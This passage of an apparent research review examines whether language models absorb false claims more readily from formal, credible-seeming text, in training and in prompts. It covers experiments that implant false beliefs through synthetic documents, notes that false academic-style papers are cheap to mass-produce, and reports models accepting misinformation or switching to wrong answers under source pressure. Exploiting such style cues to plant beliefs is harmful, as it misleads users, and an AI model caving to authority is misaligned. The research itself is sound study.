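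Models can respond to source names in other settings. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models given conflicting facts in a prompt clearly prefer sources with a more credible reputation. It presents the facts in tables to limit the influence of writing style. In training, the random strings used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had an effect because one string had been a reliable guide in earlier training text. An invented institute in a synthetic document has no such record, but well-known institutions have a reputation from pretraining, and they made no difference either. Perhaps models don't use that reputation when they learn from new documents, or perhaps its effect was too small to detect.

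The biography experiment may also have been more sensitive because it used equal amounts of text for two conflicting invented versions, so a slight advantage could decide which one the model favored. The synthetic documents about a claim all supported the same false version, which competed only with what the model already knew. But formal text also had an advantage when the biographies didn't conflict, so the conflict can't explain the whole difference, and how much it does explain is unknown.

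The amount of text was also very different. The model saw each version of a biography 25 times, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim. On direct questions, belief was close to its maximum, which would hide a small effect of style. If formal wording added 0.37 to the log-odds of belief, a belief rate of 50 percent would rise to 59 percent, but a rate of 93 percent would rise only to 95 percent.

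This ceiling can't explain why credible sources failed to raise belief when the model chose between full descriptions of two worlds. Belief on that test kept rising as the number of documents increased, so there was still room for credible sources to help, and plain language did lower belief. Repeating the rewrites with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, where belief first appears, would show whether using more documents hid any effect on direct questions.

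Slocum and colleagues suggest that the wording of the tests may have contributed to the drop. The tests describe the two worlds in highly technical terms, so a model that has learned the claim in plain language has to recognize it in different words. The researchers did not test this explanation by rewriting the descriptions in plain language, so it remains conjecture.

Other evidence supports the idea that the training text should resemble the test in form. Zhao and colleagues ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 models. Wikipedia-style articles were among the least effective ways to teach facts, and question-and-answer pairs were among the most effective. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024 correctly answered only 11 percent of questions about them. An encyclopedia's formal style therefore doesn't guarantee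 that a model will learn its claims.

Long articles also contain many facts, some of them hard to pick out, so style isn't the only difference. These experiments used small training sets, typically 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues expect different results from larger ones. With a similarly small amount of text, the same model learned to write in ten tones, from formal to sarcastic, well enough that another model matched 96.3 percent of its replies to the right tone. A model can evidently pick up a style quickly while learning few of the facts in a text.

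Finally, LLaMA-2-7B is older and much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, the model Slocum and colleagues used. Based on size alone, we would expect the larger model to have a stronger preference for formal text, since the preference for newspapers grew with size in the Pythia family. But the newer model also had different training data and additional training as an assistant, and either could have weakened that preference. No direct comparison supports this explanation, so it too is conjecture.

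### Newer experiments on style

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the biography contest between registers on a current model. Some studies have set conflicting facts against each other in models newer than LLaMA-2. One of them, *Where Knowledge Collides*, did not compare styles. It found a near tie between the conflicting versions in some models, including small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, as one would expect when neither version has an advantage.

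The language of a text can affect which of two otherwise evenly matched claims a model repeats. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) describes experiments in which models were given conflicting invented facts, one in a widely used language and the other in a less common one. In one example, English text says that people in 2048 track their health with genetic analytics, while Tamil text says that they use wearable monitors. When asked in Danish, models gave the English version in 90 percent of their answers. Danish is closely related to English, which may have helped, but models generally favored the version from the more widely used language. The experiments included Llama-3.1-8B and supplied the facts through both fine-tuning and prompts. Newer models can therefore favor one version of a fact because of the form in which it appears, though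 the difference here was in language rather than style.

Results from pretraining on a single register look quite different from those of the biography experiment. Myntti and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens from one web register at a time, then averaged their scores on nine standard benchmarks. The model trained on news did surprisingly poorly, while the one trained on opinion, which includes reviews and opinion blogs, came fourth. A model trained on all the registers mixed together beat every single-register model. But news and opinion pages discuss different things, and the benchmarks covered science questions, common sense and reading, not whether the models believed claims from their training text. The results therefore don't contradict the preference for newspaper style when facts conflict directly.

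Some recent experiments on false claims include several styles without comparing them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used seven style instructions to generate answers with true and false outcomes, but they compared the datasets, not the styles. Churina and colleagues likewise trained on five registers together.

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) come closest to varying register and truth together, in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They started with 191,817 true and false claims from two fact-checking datasets. A language model restated each claim in five ways, including an authoritative version ("According to a widely recognized authority"), an emotional one and a sensationalist one. A second model checked that the restatements kept the original meaning.

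De Lima and colleagues then fine-tuned models to label each claim as supported or refuted. They reduced the loss on false claims in one chosen framing by a fixed factor, so training did less to correct mistakes on those claims. With suitable settings, the models labeled more false claims in that framing as supported, while their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

The models were trained only to predict the labels, and the text of the claims did not contribute to the loss. The experiment therefore changed how readily a model accepts a claim it is shown, not whether it comes to believe the claim. Some framings also add content as well as style. An authoritative version cites an unnamed expert source, and the sensationalist version of a claim about Stevie Ray Vaughan's birthplace calls him a "blues legend". No published experiment appears to train models on the text of matched true and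 false claims in different styles and then measure what they believe.

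## Why would a model come to favour formal text?

The models in the biography experiments preferred newspapers and scientific reports to novels and social media posts, even though no version of a person's life was truer than another. Li and colleagues think the models had learned in pretraining that formal text usually agrees with other text. Other researchers have shown that a model can learn to make more use of statements from a source that has proved reliable. Another proposal is that a model works out what kind of author is probably writing and answers as that author would. These explanations could all be partly right, but they differ on whether style affects what a model learns or only which learned claims it repeats.

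### Agreement with the rest of the training text

Li and colleagues propose that a model uses style to estimate whether a new text will agree with other text, and so whether its facts are worth learning. They call this the consistency hypothesis. They could not control LLaMA-2-7B's pretraining data, so they gave it new cues and set how often text with each cue agreed with other text.

The simplest cue was the opening "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper, taken from one of two lists, A and B. The researchers divided their invented people into two groups:

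- **Evidence people** had two conflicting biographies, one from a newspaper on list A and one from a newspaper on list B. They also had several biographies in a neutral style with no source, which supported one version or the other. At a ratio of 9 to 1, nine of these agreed with list A and one with list B.
- **Test people** had only the two conflicting biographies, so nothing else in the training text favored either version.

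Any preference for list A's version of a test person's life had to come from list A's record with the evidence people. The model had almost no preference when the lists had equal support. As the support became more lopsided, the model's preference for the better-supported list grew for every attribute. At a ratio of 9 to 1, this preference kept growing until about the tenth pass over the data.

A model could have done this by memorizing which names were on which list. Li and colleagues therefore tried a less obvious cue. Every biography came from "Global News", with a volume number below 1,000 for version A and above 1,000 for version B. The model again came to prefer the better-supported version. The researchers take this as a sign that models can base a preference on comparing numbers. But counting digits would have been enough, because only the volume numbers above 1,000 have more than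 three digits.

The position of the source name mattered too. A newspaper's name at the end of a biography comes too late to affect the prediction of the birth date. When a model was trained with the names at the start, biographies attributed to newspapers on the same list produced similar internal activity. The two lists were indistinguishable by internal activity in a model trained with the names at the end. This comparison didn't use preference scores, so it doesn't show how much the position changed the model's preferences.

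Li and colleagues then used the same method to compare two real styles, newspapers and novels. Without any supporting biographies, the model clearly preferred the newspaper version. The preference disappeared when equal numbers of neutral biographies supported each style. When those supporting the novels outnumbered those supporting the newspapers by 9 to 1, the model preferred the novel version for the test people as well.

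This is the best evidence that ease of learning doesn't fully explain the model's preference for formal text. Newspaper sentences were as compact and regular after the reversal as before it, so if the model favored them only for being easier to learn from, the newspapers' record with other people should have made no difference. Ease of learning may still contribute, but text about other people outweighed it.

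The experiment shows that agreement with other text can create or reverse a preference, but not that it created the original one. Showing that would require changing how often formal text agrees with the rest of a pretraining collection, which Li and colleagues say was too expensive. The cue was also far more informative than any on the web, because the fine-tuning text consisted entirely of short biographies that either agreed or conflicted. "Agreement" here only means that more biographies repeat one version, so a false version repeated consistently in many biographies would give its source the same advantage as a true one.

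### Learning which source to learn from

A year earlier, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with reliable and unreliable strings had separated two steps that Li and colleagues combined. The model first learned how reliable each source was, and only then trained on new statements from both.

The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with aliases. A "definition" linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. The tag and the alias were both random strings, so the model could not have learned in pretraining which tag to rely on. The training text also had questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living, on separate lines from the definitions.

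| Stage | Tag | People | Questions and answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | 1,000 | Answers fit the person in the definition |
| 1 | Unreliable | 1,000 | Answers don't fit the person in the definition |
| 2 | Reliable | 320 | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | 320 | None |

If a definition with the unreliable tag linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about abc would describe someone else. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on new definitions, then asked it about the people in them. These definitions were correct under both tags, and nothing in that stage rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently.

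Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the definitions equally well under both tags, so a test of memorized wording would have missed the difference.

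This effect is called implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text, without being designed to. The effect became noticeable at about a billion weights and grew with model size. It also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to web text.

One result fits poorly with the idea that the model came to trust the reliable tag. The researchers also included a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. They had no explanation for this. When they trained on everything in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag. The gap between reliable and unreliable tags is well established, but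 part of it may come from learning to disregard a bad source rather than to favor a good one.

Word order mattered here, as it did for Li and colleagues, and this time the researchers measured the models' answers. The effect was clear only when the person's name came after both the tag and the alias. When the order was alias, name and tag, the effect disappeared on the direct questions and was weaker on the others. A byline at the top of an article could therefore affect what a model learns from it more than a source note at the bottom. A formal style has an advantage over both because it is usually apparent from the opening words.

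### What might cause the effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested two mechanisms. One depends on gradients, which determine how each training example changes the weights. If $g_d$ is the gradient of the loss on a definition and $g_q$ the gradient on a question about the same person, a small training step on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, (g_q \cdot g_d)$$

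where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The more the two gradients point the same way, the more the definition helps with the question. The first stage may have moved the model to a point where the gradients agree for definitions with the reliable tag and agree less for the others.

They measured this after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, and two measures of agreement showed it. Another measure, the distance between the gradients, showed no such effect or possibly the opposite, perhaps because the gradients were larger for the reliable tag. Standard training is thought to encourage this kind of agreement more strongly when each step uses a small batch of examples. As expected, the effect weakened with larger batches and practically vanished when each step used the whole dataset. But the models trained that way did worse at everything, so this is weak support.

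The other mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different places, then learn to retrieve from only one of them. If so, its internal activity while it answers might reveal which tag a definition had. A probe could recover the tag when the alias came before it, but not when definitions had the standard order of tag, alias and name. The effect occurred with both orders, so the model apparently doesn't need to retrieve the tag when it answers. It could still be searching only the store of reliable definitions, and retrieving noise when a definition isn't there.

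The model seems to have done more than learn to read the tags as "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by using those words in place of the tags, with only the second stage of training. The model learned "is" statements better than "is not" statements when tested directly on the name, but not when tested on the person's country or other attributes, so a plain denial had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues later found, similarly, that a notice saying a document was false did not stop models from learning its more plausible claims.

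### Guessing who is writing

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes an explanation based on who writes web text. A model can predict a page better if it can tell whether the page comes from a health agency or a conspiracy site. Sources that tend to be truthful may share other features, such as a formal style, and the model can group them into what the paper calls a truthful persona. On this account, the model infers from a question what kind of author would be answering, and gives the answer that author would give.

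If so, the question alone should indicate whether the model's answer will be true. Joshi and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activity of Alpaca, an early chat model, as it read questions from TruthfulQA, before it had written anything. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with a score of about 65 percent on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, which was better than chance but far from reliable. The researchers suggest that the probe was detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

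They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. According to an automatic judge, truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. After fine-tuning on false answers, they fell to 10 percent. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question sets didn't help, so the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions. The training may have taught Alpaca which kind of author to imitate.

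But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers still lowered it to 31 percent. So there is stronger evidence that a model can adopt a generally untruthful mode than a generally truthful one.

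### Truthful and untruthful calculators

Joshi and colleagues used arithmetic to test where such a persona could come from. They trained small models from scratch on equations, each labeled with the invented agent who wrote it. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, an agent might write 5 or 1 as the result for 3 and 2.

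Some collections had a truthful persona, with two agents using the true meaning of every operator at least 80 percent of the time and two others at most 20 percent of the time. In other collections, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no agent was reliable in general. A probe trained on half of the operators predicted whether the model would answer truthfully on the other half, and its predictions were better when the collection had a truthful persona.

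A further experiment tested whether the model extends an agent's reputation to a new subject. Four agents appeared in training with only three of the four operators. One of them, G, was truthful on all three. When the other agents formed truthful and untruthful groups, the model attributed the true answer on the fourth operator to G. When they didn't, it tended to attribute a false one, apparently because the agent whose record most resembled G's was wrong about that operator. In both cases the training data included true results for the fourth operator from at least one other agent, so a lack of information doesn't explain the false answers.

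The model also seemed to compute both answers before writing one. Probes of its activity just before the result recovered the true answer in 92 to 100 percent of cases and the false one in 79 to 96 percent, whichever kind of agent was supposed to be writing. They recovered the results of an unrelated operation less than half the time. A model could therefore hold a true and a false version of a claim at once, and the apparent author would determine which one it writes.

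The experiment did not test style. Each equation began with a label that identified its agent, whereas a model trained on web text often has to guess the author from the writing. The experiment supports the idea that models group authors by reliability, but it doesn't show whether they group them by how formally they write.

### A preference without any judgement of reliability

Joshi and colleagues' account has a consequence that is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a model has learned what formal and casual text each tend to say about fennel and night vision, and that a question brings both to mind in some proportion:

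$$P(\text{claim} \mid q) = w_F \, p_F + w_C \, p_C$$

Here $p_F$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities of the claim in formal and casual text, and $w_F$ and $w_C$ are the weights the question $q$ gives to each kind of text. Suppose a neatly worded question gives formal text a weight of 0.7 and casual text 0.3. If the claim has a probability of 0.6 in formal text and 0.1 in casual text, the model affirms it with probability $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the claim is more common in forum posts than in abstracts, the result is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.25$.

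A model can learn claims equally well from formal and informal text, yet repeat the formal ones more often when tested. This happens because the model matches the register of the question, and test questions are usually neat and grammatical. An experimenter could easily mistake this for the model treating formal text as more reliable.

The two explanations predict different answers to a sloppy question. Under the matching explanation, if the question reverses the weights, the claim from formal text falls from 0.45 to 0.25 and the preference switches to casual text. A model that had learned more from formal text would keep its preference. The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when Li and colleagues used florid test sentences, which is some evidence against the matching explanation.

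Register matching also complicates the reversal experiment. The biographies that supported the novels were in a neutral style, and so were the test sentences. The model could have produced the reversal by learning that novels are reliable, or merely by learning that neutral sentences tend to agree with novels. The researchers could separate these possibilities by repeating the experiment with test sentences in newspaper style. If the model still gave the novels' version, it would have learned more about novels than that neutral sentences agree with them.

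### What later work has changed

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the reversal experiment in pretraining, where it would be most informative. Later work has mostly revised the explanations.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that models can learn to recognize unreliable text without stylistic clues. In their artificial texts, true and false statements used exactly the same vocabulary, but the models learned to separate them by comparing the fact in the text with the one they had memorized. They learned to do this even when 99.9 percent of the texts were true, though not when all of them were. This learning took much longer than memorizing the facts, so a model might rely on style early in training and on recognized errors later.

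If that is right, style should matter least when a text contains a mistake the model can detect. Good writing would not make an abstract credible if it put the retina in the ear. The fennel claim has little overlap with what the model has already learned, so style could have more effect.

Other work supports the general picture without testing style directly. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reinterprets implicit meta-learning as an inference about whether a source is reliable, and cites a second demonstration of the effect, from 2023. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), newer research suggests that models have a range of internal directions for truth, from general to subject-specific, rather than a single one. A model might then treat scientific prose as a sign of reliability in medicine but not in sport, so the fennel claim would need its own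 test, whatever the results for biographies.

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in models, argues that ordinary pretraining all but forces a model to rely on style. Developers train it on documents in no particular order and without source labels, so it has to distinguish sources mostly by superficial features of the writing.

Several teams have tried adding the missing labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each page's website name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text, and the models learned more efficiently. The paper suggests that the models may have learned to prioritise useful sources, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did. But topic labels worked about as well in the same study, so grouping the documents may have been enough to help.

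*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reached a different result on topics. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but labels for topic, format or educational quality brought no noticeable gain. If labels helped mainly by identifying reliable pages, quality scores should have been among the most useful, unless the models could already infer quality from the text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the website name and the rest of the address both contribute. The name usually indicates format and quality, and the rest usually indicates the topic.

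Training with labels may even make a model worse at judging unlabelled text. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were less accurate at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. The difference disappeared with longer prompts. These studies measured how well models learn in general, not whether they absorb false claims, so learned trust remains plausible but unconfirmed at the scale of pretraining.

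Slocum and colleagues found that credible institutions didn't strengthen false beliefs, which is harder to explain by learned trust. One reason may be that the cue was weak. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made their tags less reliable, the difference between the tags shrank, and it vanished when each tag was right only half the time. A famous university's name appears in accurate reports, in hoaxes and in articles about hoaxes, so it may be a much weaker signal than a tag that is always right.

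### Is it a mistake to rely on style?

People use style as a clue too, and often sensibly. Suppose that formal pages answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time and casual pages 60 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If a formal page and a casual page disagree, the odds that the formal one is right are

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6} = 6$$

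or six to one. A model that ignored register here would throw away useful evidence. If people then publish enough false abstracts to bring formal pages down to 60 percent as well, the odds become even. A model that still favored the abstract by six to one would be relying on a fact about the web that was no longer true. Imitating the style costs very little, and the synthetic document experiments already use language models to produce false academic papers by the thousand.

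More training could correct a model's preference for formal text, since the preference for newspapers disappeared once the supporting text no longer favored them. But the correction depends on other text that contradicts the false abstracts. If the only people writing about fennel and night vision are those promoting the claim, that text won't exist, and the model will keep favoring the abstracts' style. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could similarly gain credibility from being widespread. *Whose Facts Win?* reports that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse models' preference for the more credible one, at least in prompts.

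A cue that is nearly always right can also outweigh direct evidence. In one version of the alias experiment, the reliable tag marked true definitions for 95 percent of people, and the unreliable tag marked false definitions for 95 percent. The model learned more from a false definition with the reliable tag than from a true definition with the unreliable tag, even though its training text included questions and answers that contradicted the false definition.

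## Do models also trust professional wording when they read it in a prompt?

The best-known study found that models accepted false medical claims far more often in hospital notes than in forum posts, but the notes and posts contained different claims. When researchers keep the claim the same, the name of a source often strongly affects a model's answer, while writing style has weak or inconsistent effects. None of these experiments changes the model's weights, so they can't show what training on the same text would do.

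### Hospital notes and forum posts

In February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a large test of medical misinformation in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts and counted how often a model accepted a false claim. (The announcement from the lead researchers' institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives smaller totals of nine models and over a million prompts.) The fullest description of the material is in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an article on the site HealthManagement.org. There were three kinds:

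- **Discharge notes:** real summaries that a hospital wrote when patients went home. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each.
- **Forum posts:** 140 examples of health misinformation, which physicians picked from more than 760 real posts.
- **Clinical scenarios:** short invented cases, which physicians wrote and checked. Mount Sinai gives their number as 300.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that when a base prompt asked models to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information, they accepted 46.1 percent of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9 percent of those in Reddit posts. They rarely accepted false claims in clinical scenarios.

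Many people concluded that the style of the notes caused the gap. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said that what matters for these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". A *Lancet* commentary, reposted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, describes models as particularly vulnerable to an authoritative tone. An article on Science-Based Medicine goes further and states that the Reddit versions phrased the same false claims more casually.

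But the notes and the posts contained different claims. The physicians invented recommendations for the notes, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus, or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The posts contained myths that were already circulating, such as one about rectal garlic and another that certain foods are equivalent to prescription blood thinners.

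Let $A(c, r)$ be the rate at which models accept claims $c$ in setting $r$. With $N$ for notes and $P$ for posts, the gap has two parts:

$$A(c_N, N) - A(c_P, P) = \big[A(c_N, N) - A(c_N, P)\big] + \big[A(c_N, P) - A(c_P, P)\big]$$

The gap on the left side is 37.2 percentage points. The first bracket is the effect of moving the same claims from a forum post to a note, and the second is the effect of changing the claims. The study didn't measure $A(c_N, P)$ or $A(c_P, N)$. If models would accept the cold-milk advice 40 percent of the time in a forum post, the setting would account for only about 6 points of the gap.

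The claims probably account for a good part of the difference. Advice to drink cold milk sounds harmless, unlike advice to insert garlic rectally. A model's training text is also more likely to include a correction of a popular myth than of a recommendation that two physicians have just made up. The setting could have an effect apart from its professional wording, because a discharge note surrounds one false sentence with correct medical detail, which makes the error harder to find than in a post entirely about the myth. The clinical scenarios are a further reason to doubt the role of professional wording, because physicians wrote them too and the models seldom accepted their false claims.

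To find out how much register matters, researchers would have to test every claim in both settings, including the cold-milk advice as a Reddit post and the garlic myth as a discharge recommendation.

### A senior clinician's endorsement

Omar and colleagues did keep the claims fixed in another part of the study, where they added one of ten logical fallacies to the prompt. According to Science-Based Medicine, an appeal to authority, which said a senior clinician endorsed the recommendation, raised acceptance from 32 to 35 percent across all the material. A "slippery slope" warning about the consequences of ignoring the advice raised it to 34 percent. Most of the other fallacies lowered acceptance, and the claim that many people supported the statement cut it to about one in eight.

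A doctor's endorsement raised acceptance by 3 points, compared with the 37-point gap between discharge notes and forum posts. Appeals to authority raised acceptance in the discharge notes and clinical scenarios but made no meaningful difference in the forum posts.

Even the 3 points may not come entirely from the endorsement. In the sample prompts that Science-Based Medicine gives, the base version asks whether the recommendation contains anything medically incorrect, while the authority version asks whether the statement is medically correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would reject the claim in the base version and accept it in the authority version.

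The share of false claims accepted varied much more between models than between framings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accepted 10.6 percent overall, while the small Gemma-3-4B accepted more than 60 percent. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights averaged over 45 percent, and those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25 percent. Today's leading models would probably accept fewer false claims, but register might still affect which ones they accept.

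### Changing the style and keeping the claim

An earlier experiment found that scientific style did little to make a paragraph more convincing to a model. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and paragraphs from real web pages arguing for each answer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which answer it chose. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model chose the answer that paragraph supported.

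They then had another model rewrite the "yes" paragraphs. Some versions added scientific references, and others used a more objective tone or technical language. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the changes in style left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence to say that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

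This is evidence against a general preference for scientific prose, but the models included LLaMA-2 and the original GPT-4, which are now old. The prompt also told them to use only the information in the text, which may have made them less likely to assess whether the text was reliable.

Most later work studies how models respond to a text's supposed author rather than its style. One exception is *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), which tested whether models wrongly call real celebrity gossip fake because of how it is written. The researchers rewrote 50 genuine gossip articles in the style of hard news. If models trusted that style, they should have called fewer of the articles fake after the rewrite. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 10 percent fake both before and after, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22 to 32 percent.

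The increase for GPT-5.2 may be due to chance. Its answers changed on nine articles, seven of them for the worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time if both directions were equally likely. With only 50 articles, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from formal style.

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) gave models a table or figure from a scientific paper and a claim about it, then reworded the claim without changing its meaning. The rewording barely changed accuracy in any model family or size. Changing "considerably" to "dramatically" made models less likely to accept a claim, whether or not the evidence supported it, but that edit also makes the claim stronger. These models could check each claim against the evidence. Style might matter more when someone asks about fennel and night vision, since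 they usually don't supply any evidence.

### Changing the source and keeping the claim

Named sources have larger effects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. The researchers added one sentence in favor of a plausible wrong answer and varied who endorsed it. The sentence could be the user's own view, such as "I believe the answer is B", or could attribute that answer to a friend, a professor or a standard textbook.

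The models switched to a wrong answer far more often when an expert or reference work backed it than when the user did, and least often when an unqualified third party did. They also switched more often when the prompt gave the source a higher accuracy rate (20, 50 or 90 percent). When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

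The sentence about the textbook was worded as plainly as the one about the friend, so the effect came from the source mentioned, not from professional wording. The effect isn't clearly a fault, because a textbook is usually right. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct.

Models also favor some kinds of source when the names are new to them. *Whose Facts Win?* attributed conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products to invented sources, and 11 of the 13 models it tested preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Giving a person an academic title had only a slight effect. Repetition can reverse these preferences, and it mattered far more than the number of supporters. Showing the same social media user's table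 twice shifted answers by about 30 points on average, while listing two users above a single table shifted them by about 6.

The name of a real source can strongly affect which text a model prefers, and the effect depends on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different sources to equivalent texts and had 12 models choose between them. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 percent of comparisons for health papers but only 19 percent for computer vision papers, so they weren't simply choosing a prestigious name. But the researchers asked which item was better, for example which story had higher journalistic standards, and a model can reasonably use an outlet's reputation to answer that without believing its claims.

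### An outlet's name compared with other signs of authority

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, come closest to comparing different signs of reliability in one experiment. They showed screenshots of news articles to seven models that can read images, and asked whether each was a credible, trustworthy news source. They varied one cue at a time along with the quality of the article's evidence, then calculated

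$$\text{SOI} = \frac{|\beta_{\text{cue}}|}{|\beta_{\text{content}}|}$$

where each $\beta$ measures how much a factor moved the model's judgment. A value above 1 means that the cue mattered more than the evidence. The table gives the values for four of the models.

| Model | Outlet's name | Web domain | Page layout | Authority cited in the text | Named author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
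| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The outlet's name outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models, while an authority cited in the text had almost no effect in any of them. This suggests that models respond more to some signs of authority than to others.

However, the design favored the outlet's name because the question was about the source. When Liao and Cao told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, the effect of the name, which had overridden the evidence, fell by 89 percent. When they asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, the outlet's name made almost no difference. The model could evidently read the article well enough, but it used the name when asked to judge the outlet.

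Their measure of evidence also included style. The two versions of each article gave the same facts, but one cited named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational framing. The better-sourced version raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's log-odds of calling the source credible by about 3.2, whether or not the outlet was respected. Some of that increase could come from the more sober wording, which would make this one of the larger effects of style in a prompt, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the attributions.

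### Recognizing a reliable source without using it

A model can know which source is more reliable and still ignore the difference. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios and tested 13 models on them. In one test, two observers gave conflicting reports, and the prompt stated how often each had been right before. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged:

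$$\Delta_{\text{hist}} = \Pr(\text{B} \mid \text{B's observer has the better record}) - \Pr(\text{B} \mid \text{A's observer has it})$$

In the most tightly controlled scenarios, GPT-6 Sol always identified and followed the better observer, so $\Delta_{\text{hist}}$ was 100 points. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better observer 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. GPT-5.4 identified the better observer every time, but swapping the records changed its choices by only 6.3 points.

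Drawing attention to the records helped some models. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. After they also organized the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence, it reached 64.4 points. A null result for style in a prompt could therefore mean that the model didn't detect the style, or that it detected the style but had no reason to use it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by also asking the model which text looks more reliable.

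### From the prompt to the weights

Text in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that accepts the cold-milk advice in a discharge note won't repeat it in the next conversation unless the note is there again. What the model would learn from training on the note depends on the gradient of the loss, which the prompt experiments don't measure. Presenting a claim in an abstract could even make a model more likely to accept it in a prompt but learn less from it in training, because the model would predict the claim better and its weights would change less.

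The prompt experiments also use finished assistants, whose later training may have taught them to defer to experts or to be wary of social media. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models fine-tuned differently from the same Llama base. Such preferences may not have existed while the base model was learning from the web.

The cues that matter also appear to differ between training and prompts. In training, Li and colleagues found a moderate advantage for formal register, while Slocum and colleagues found that credible institutions made no clear difference. In prompts, the source's name usually matters more than the register, which usually has little effect. Slocum and colleagues also found that one model could recognize documents as false when asked, but still learned their more plausible claims when trained on them. The comparison across studies is rough because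 the models and tasks differ, but it gives little support to the idea that a single learned sense of reliability determines both what a model trusts in a prompt and what it learns in training.

If the same learned cue did control both, researchers should be able to find a link in at least three ways:

- **Across models:** those that defer most to formal text in a prompt should also learn false claims more readily from formal text than from casual text.
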